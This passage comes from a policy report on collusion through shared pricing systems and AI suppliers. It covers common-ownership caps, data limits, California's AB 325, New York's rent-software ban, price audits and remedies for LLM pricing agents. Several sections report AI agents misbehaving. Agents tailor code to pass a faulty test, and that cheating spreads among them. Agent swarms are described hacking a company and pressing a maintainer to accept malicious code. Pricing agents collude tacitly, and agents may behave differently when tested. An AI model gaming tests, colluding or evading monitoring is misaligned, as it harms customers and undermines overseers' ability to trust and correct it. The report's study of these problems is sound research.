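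Contracts are another safeguard, but they bind the supplier and its staff, so a ban on sharing confidential text does not remove a tendency the model already had at release. The supplier's incentives are more reassuring. A supplier that charges for usage does not directly earn more when its clients raise prices, unlike a pricing vendor that takes a share of its clients' profits.

Competition between suppliers also helps, because firms that use different models are less likely to share a flaw. The benefit depends on how differently the models behave, and mixing models did not reliably lower prices in the simulations.

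### How cheating spread among agents

Vaid, of Harvard Business School, tested whether bad behaviour can pass from one agent to another. His 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a problem they could not solve. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

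Some agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The figures in the table are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
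| A team record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The comparison between 4 and 94 per cent exaggerates the influence of teammates. In another experiment, 44 per cent of agents cheated with no accepted cheat in the record, and one accepted cheat raised this to 96 per cent. Much of the variation came from a single sentence that told agents the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and received this sentence, 30 cheated. Those 30 had no contact with one another but responded to the same words in the same way. Correlated behaviour could arise at separate companies by the same process.

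Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could read the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share that cheated grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents gave warnings, the final share was 12 per cent instead of 30. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

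The experiments give some support to the argument about separate sessions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent, not much higher than for agents that had seen an empty record.

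The choice of supplier mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company therefore cannot assume that one supplier's models will always be safer.

These agents were teammates on the same problem, not agents working for competing firms, and the researcher deliberately showed them each other's work. They had no client secrets to pass on and no prices to raise. Rival companies would not normally give their agents a shared record, although their agents might read the same public code or trade on the same marketplace. The results show that agents can pick up rule-breaking from what they read, but they don't show that it would spread between companies.

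Anderson describes two real incidents involving groups of agents. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In the other, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. As he describes them, neither incident involved a model carrying one client's secrets to another or coordinating on behalf of competing clients, and neither did Vaid's experiments. Such a case would be hard to spot because each company can inspect only its own agents' sessions, and a supplier that stores nothing has no records to compare afterwards.

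## Options for oversight

A company that uses a shared system can inspect only its own dealings with it, so checks on the whole system have to come from the operator or from a government. Governments can restrict who runs such a system, what data it uses and how, and can appoint someone to monitor it. Most existing rules deal with one industry or one kind of harm. For example, a cap on shareholdings might have changed the coal case, but it would not have affected RealPage, which collected landlords' data without owning shares in them.

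### Capping stakes in rival companies

In 2017 the law professor Eric Posner and the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a limit on common ownership in industries with only a few competitors. An investor would be safe from government lawsuits under section 7 of the Clayton Act if it owned no more than 1 per cent of the whole industry, or if it owned shares in only one of the competing companies. Index funds could own more if they became purely passive, which would mean copying other shareholders' votes and not talking to managers.

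Suppose an industry has four airlines, each worth $20 billion, and an investor owns 5 per cent of each. The investor's shares are worth $4 billion, but the limit is $800 million, so it would have to sell four-fifths of them or move all its money into one airline. Posner and his co-authors calculated that investors would lose little, since they could still spread their money across industries.

A cap works best where each company has a large shareholder with no stake in its rivals. In the earlier example, a fund owns 10 per cent of each of two rivals, and each rival also has a founder who owns 10 per cent of it. Cutting the fund's stakes to 1 per cent lowers λ, the weight a firm's managers put on a rival's profit, from 0.5 to about 0.01, and the predicted price from 48.6 to 40.2. But if the founders have already sold out to savers with tiny stakes, λ stays close to 1 even after the cut, because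 it depends on how large the fund's stakes are relative to the other shareholders'. The proposal might create some large shareholders with no stake in rivals, because it lets an investor own as much as it likes of a single company.

Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld objected that the evidence from airlines was too weak to justify such a large change, and that the threat of lawsuits would discourage large shareholders from holding managers to account. They suggested nearly the opposite rule, a safe harbour for investors who hold no more than 15 per cent of a company, have no seat on its board and engage only in normal corporate governance. This would protect most of what large index funds do, but "normal" is hard to define. For example, the states in the coal case and the asset managers they sued would disagree about whether pressing a company for its production plans is normal.

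Scott Hemphill and Marcel Kahan examined how a shared owner could weaken competition, and found most of the suggested ways either untested or not worth the risk for the investor. They took one, which they called selective omission, more seriously. For example, an investor in several airlines presses each one for changes that benefit all its holdings, such as lower costs, but keeps quiet about a fare cut that would help one airline at the others' expense. Rules about what investors may say to managers, like the commitments Vanguard made in the coal case, can't prevent this, because the investor only has to stay silent. A cap on holdings could reduce it by making the investor's stakes in the other airlines smaller.

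Later evidence partly supports the design of the 2017 proposal. The cap exempts passive index funds, so it would most affect investors with large stakes in several airlines and little else, and Azar and Vives's results were least favourable to those investors. Under the proposal, the three asset managers in the coal case could have kept their shares only by giving up the votes and meetings that the states complained about. However, fewer large shareholders would be left to challenge bad managers. The cap would also not affect Aladdin, because BlackRock could sell every airline share it manages and still hold its clients' portfolios on the system.

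### Separating a platform from its own trading

A government can also forbid an operator to compete with the firms it observes. The United States did this to railways in 1906, when Congress barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Under the same rule, Amazon would have to make its retail arm a separate company, and the marketplace would no longer gain from copying sellers' products. BlackRock would have to sell Aladdin, which would resolve Amundi's complaint about depending on a competitor.

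Separation removes the incentive to misuse data instead of relying on staff and software to prevent misuse. It also has the largest drawbacks of any option. Zhu and Liu found that shipping costs fell and demand rose when Amazon began selling a product itself, and shoppers would lose some of those benefits under separation. If AI companies had been barred from selling products that compete with their customers', Anthropic could not have launched Claude Code, and programmers would have had fewer tools to choose from.

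Companies may also find ways around the rule. In February 2019 India barred foreign-owned marketplaces from hosting sellers in which they held stakes. Amazon's stake in the parent of Cloudtail, one of the largest sellers on its Indian site, soon fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and Cloudtail went back to selling there.

Separation does not address the risks from operators that have no business of their own in the market, such as RealPage, which does not rent out apartments, and Informed Sources, which did not sell petrol.

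### Limiting the data

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets a platform compete with its users but restricts the data it may use to do so. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Article 6(2) forbids them to use "in competition with business users, any data that is not publicly available" if those users or their customers generated it on the platform. Amazon was among the first six gatekeepers, and the rule has applied to it since March 2024.

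The wording is broader than that of many confidentiality contracts. It would cover how often shoppers return a seller's kettles, and if it applied to AI suppliers, it would probably cover both the text a customer like Cursor submits and how much that customer spends on a model. But it allows Amazon to choose products from public rankings, so it could not have prevented most of what Zhu and Liu observed. It also does not stop an operator from using one client's data to advise another, as RealPage did.

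For that problem, US authorities once had a simple test. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidance for health care that included a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

- A third party ran it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it.
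- Nobody could identify an individual provider's data from the results.

Companies in other industries came to rely on the same conditions. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official at the department, argued that modern algorithms can work out a competitor's strategy even from old, aggregated data. The withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, but companies can no longer count on meeting the conditions to protect them.

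Several of the practices in these cases would still have failed the conditions of the old safe harbour. Informed Sources passed on prices within minutes, and RealPage updated its records every night. Amazon treated data on Fortem's car-boot organiser as aggregated even though Fortem made almost all the sales. However, RealPage's clients received only a recommended rent and could not realistically identify a competitor's data from it. The safe harbour was meant to address what people could learn from a survey, but a pricing program can use data that its clients never see.

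Age limits on shared data are also weaker than they appear. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example compete monthly and can detect cheating only through shared data. Without a delay, collusion holds if the weight each firm puts on next month's profit, δ, is at least 0.53. A three-month delay raises that minimum to 0.81, and a twelve-month delay raises it to 0.95. Firms that discount the future only for interest would have a δ above 0.95, so even a twelve-month delay would not stop them from colluding.

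Aggregation has a similar limit. If one of five equal landlords secretly cuts its rent by $200, the average falls by $40. The other four can tell that rents have fallen, but not which landlord cut its rent or whether weaker demand was the cause. They could still retaliate by lowering their own rents, but they would sometimes punish a landlord that had done nothing.

Firewalls need to cover how people use data as well as who can see it. Huang's job at Capital One required access to card records, so a barrier around the fraud department would not have stopped him. An alert triggered when a fraud analyst adds up sales by retailer might have stopped him. But someone would then have to monitor employees' searches, which are themselves revealing, as Bloomberg's clients discovered.

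### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325 restricts how companies use pricing software. The governor approved it on 6 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that relies on "competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise affect prices or commercial terms. Commercial terms include output and level of service. The definition covers every industry and does not require AI or a computer.

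Using such an algorithm remains legal in most cases. The law forbids using or distributing one under a "contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing someone else "to set or adopt a recommended price or commercial term". The law does not define "coerces" or "competitor data", so courts will have to decide whether an auto-accept setting or a tedious refusal screen amounts to coercion, and whether public prices count as competitor data.

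The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under California's antitrust law now only has to show that a conspiracy is plausible, and need not "allege facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". Lawyers at Davis Polk, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the main change as a "new lower pleading standard" for the "same prohibited conduct". A companion law, SB 763, significantly raises the penalties, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

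The hotel guests in *Gibson* might have benefited from AB 325's lower pleading standard, although federal courts generally apply their own rules on what a complaint must contain. To win, the guests would still have had to prove an agreement or coercion. German petrol stations that each bought software and let it react to public prices would probably not have broken this law, even if their margins rose by 40 per cent. The pricing agents in the simulations probably would not have broken it either, because they had no agreement and nobody coerced them. AB 325 appears not to have faced a court challenge so far.

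### New York's ban on shared rent-setting software

New York's law is much stricter but covers only housing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 16 October 2025, making New York the first state to ban algorithmic rental pricing programs, according to Multifamily Dive. The law took effect on 15 December (HSF Kramer, *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect*, 2025).

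The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), concerns software that performs a "coordinating function". To do so, software must take all of these steps:

1. It collects "historical or contemporaneous prices", supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords that do not belong to the same group.
2. It analyses the data by computer, which includes training an algorithm on them.
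3. It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from this kind of "software, data analytics service, or algorithmic device". A separate provision forbids anyone from helping landlords agree not to compete, including by running or licensing such software. Software for calculating rents under rent-control and affordable-housing programmes is exempt.

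The law defines an algorithm as any computation that follows a set of rules, which is broader than HSF Kramer's description of the ban as covering AI-driven programs. A spreadsheet that averages two competitors' rents and produces a suggested rent could qualify, and so might a chatbot that looks up a few advertised rents. The law sets no age limit on data and does not distinguish between public and private information, according to the law firm Rosenberg & Estis.

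This breadth closes the gaps that critics found in RealPage's federal settlement, which still lets the company train its models on old leases and use public data. But the rule also bans software whose only effect is better forecasting. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with pricing software cut rents faster when demand was weak, and tenants in New York could lose that benefit. A similar state rule for hotels might have covered the software in *Gibson*, which was not shown to pool confidential data.

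### Is a recommended price free speech?

RealPage asked a federal court in November 2025 to block New York's law. It argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025) that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting speech. It asked for strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, but argued that the law would also fail intermediate scrutiny, the easier test for commercial speech, which requires a reasonable fit between a law and its goals.

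On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues, blocking the provision on landlords who set rents from the software's recommendations. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalised Pricing Laws* reports that the court treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them, and found that the provision would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. The court called the decision a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* quotes wording that RealPage was only "marginally" likely to win on free speech.

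New York has asked the court to reconsider and lift the injunction, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The court appears not to have ruled yet. The injunction covers only part of the law, so the separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete seems to remain in force.

The ruling matters beyond housing because many services consist of recommendations. Devlin thinks the laws most exposed to free-speech challenges are those that restrict pricing advice or businesses that act on it. AB 325 should be safer, since it punishes agreements and coercion, and courts have long allowed governments to ban price-fixing even though it involves speech. Disclosure rules may also be safer. A different New York law requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and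 it survived a free-speech challenge in October 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* (2025). But telling tenants that software helped set their rent would not lower it if every nearby landlord used the same software.

### The EU's list of critical suppliers

EU financial regulators oversee some shared systems directly. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they can designate technology suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. They published the first list on 18 November 2025. Its 19 companies include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg and the data arm of the London Stock Exchange Group.

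ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) does not include BlackRock, Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulators considered a supplier's importance to the financial system, whether clients rely on it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it, according to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). BlackRock's Aladdin seems a strong candidate, since clients can take years to leave it. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* notes that DORA excludes businesses already under equivalent supervision, which may explain BlackRock's absence, since it is a regulated financial company. That supervision may not examine Aladdin as closely as DORA would.

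Designation would not have settled the main worries about Aladdin. EIOPA describes the aim of designation as making sure suppliers manage technology risks well enough to keep their services resilient. An examiner might therefore ask whether Aladdin could survive a cyberattack, but would have less reason to ask whether BlackRock's fund managers can learn from clients' questions, or whether hundreds of investors would sell at once because they share a risk model.

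The regulators' power over foreign suppliers is also uncertain. Some entries on the list are European subsidiaries, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations, but the staff and systems that matter may be in the United States. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers.

### Auditing prices instead of code

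An auditor could also examine the prices a pricing program set, without studying how the program works. In 2024 Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a statistical test that does this. The auditor takes all the periods in which a seller charged a particular price and estimates how much more it would have earned by charging another price in those periods, given what its rivals were charging. This difference, called regret, should be very small for a seller that competes well, because it has already found its most profitable price. A seller that keeps its own price up to keep the market price high will have more regret, because it has passed up profitable price cuts.

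In the market from the Q-learning and language-model experiments, for example, each firm has a cost of 1. If both charge 1.78, each earns about 0.323 per period but could earn 0.355 by charging 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.78. The regret is about 10 per cent of profit, so both should fail the audit. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price, and both pass.

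An audit like this would avoid the argument over whether Q-learning programs collude or just learn badly. Either way, high prices hurt customers and the firm would have to fix its program. Eschenbaum used similar reasoning in a test of Australian batteries, so the method can work on real data, at least where bids are public and the market follows known rules.

The main difficulty is that auditors would have to check firms' costs, which are harder to observe than prices. The firm charging 1.78 could say that each unit costs it 1.35 instead of 1, which would make 1.78 exactly the right price for a competitive seller. Auditors would also need good estimates of demand, and a landlord with 100 apartments may sign too few leases in a month to provide them. If one firm holds a high price and another sells just below it, the second firm may pass the audit even though customers are paying too much.

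### Testing agents before use

Regulators could require tests before a company uses a pricing agent. In 2018 Harrington suggested that competition law should ban pricing programs with properties that support collusion. He suggested that officials could look for those properties by feeding the programs data and observing their prices. LivCor's settlement with nine states already includes a limited form of certification for pricing software.

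Certifying a language model by itself would mean little, because in the earlier experiments the same model's prices depended heavily on the wording of its instructions and the number of sellers. A useful certificate would have to cover the model, its instructions, its data and a range of markets, and would need renewing whenever any of these changed. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which *Institutional AI* mentions as a reason to monitor them while they work.

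### Experiments with remedies

Two experiments from 2026 tested ways to make language models compete harder. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same two-seller market as Fish and her co-authors. He gave the agents the instructions that had led to the highest prices in the earlier study, then tried three remedies, each in seven runs of 300 periods.

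| Remedy | Average price | Share of the way from competition to monopoly | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Simulated damages | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| An extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 |

To simulate damages, a program compared the market price with the competitive price in each period and used the gap to set a probability of detection. It then calculated a potential penalty from each firm's accumulated overcharges, multiplied it by that probability, and deducted the result from the firm's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had identified the cause. In the last 50 periods, the deductions came to less than 5 per cent of their profits.

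Such a small penalty was enough partly because it was immediate and the program knew the competitive price exactly. Real damages take much longer to arrive. The renters' settlement with RealPage and its clients, which covers leases going back to 2018, won final approval in October 2026. A real authority would also have to estimate the competitive price, so it would sometimes punish firms whose prices were high because of higher costs.

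The extra seller had the strongest effect, although it did not try to undercut anyone. It charged random prices centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding it lowered the competitive price to about 1.38, and the agents charged less than that. Ordinary competition from a third seller explains some of the fall but can't explain all of it, because three DeepSeek agents charged the full monopoly price in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. An unpredictable rival may be harder to coordinate with. Governments can rarely add such a seller to a real market, but they can remove barriers to new companies.

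Agents with the other set of instructions, which mentioned that lower prices lead to more sales, charged 1.40 even with no remedy in place. Rewording the instructions therefore lowered prices more than the damages did. A regulator could hardly dictate every seller's instructions, but it could ask to see them after prices rise.

*Institutional AI* also tested enforcement, using pairs of agents that chose output instead of prices, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. Without any rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably improve the results. When the same kind of ban was enforced, severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 runs (5.6 per cent), and the average score on the collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

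The enforcement used a public rulebook that set out which market outcomes counted as evidence, which penalties followed and how a firm could return to good standing. One program opened cases based on market outcomes, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither changed the agents' decisions directly. The combination of public rules and real penalties evidently mattered more than the prohibition, which fits Garra's finding that prices stayed above the competitive level in most runs with a warning alone.

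In both experiments, an enforcer saw every firm's results as they happened, and the firms could not escape it. *Institutional AI* cites 2026 research by Idowu and colleagues on obstacles outside the laboratory, such as deciding which agent caused a collusive outcome. Agents can also change identity. A company whose agent had a bad record might replace it with a fresh copy, so penalties would need to stay with the company.

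### The overseer's own view

Many of these remedies require an overseer that can see across the same companies. An auditor who tests for regret needs sellers' prices, sales and costs, data that would also be ideal for running a cartel. Someone who inspects RealPage's code can learn how thousands of buildings set their rents. EU regulators collected registers of financial firms' technology contracts to choose the 19 critical suppliers. Those registers show which banks and insurers depend on which companies, which would be useful to a hostile government or hacker.

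Criminals have already exploited a regulator's records. The SEC said in 2019 that hackers had broken into its filing system in 2016, stolen companies' unpublished results and passed them to traders, who made more than $4 million. Huang had to estimate retailers' sales from card records, but these traders could read the companies' own announcements before they were published.

Even an honest overseer can do harm by publishing too much. Germany's fuel-price unit collects and publishes prices to help drivers, but the same data gives stations' software all of their rivals' prices.

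An overseer can reduce these risks by collecting less data. Each seller could run the regret test on its own computers and send the auditor only the result, much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety software can check a bank's records without showing the text to either AI company's staff. The auditor would still need occasional access to the underlying records to check that sellers had not altered them. Sellers would also have to keep those records. Zero data retention protects a company's secrets from its AI supplier, but it can leave an investigator with nothing to examine unless the company keeps its own copy.
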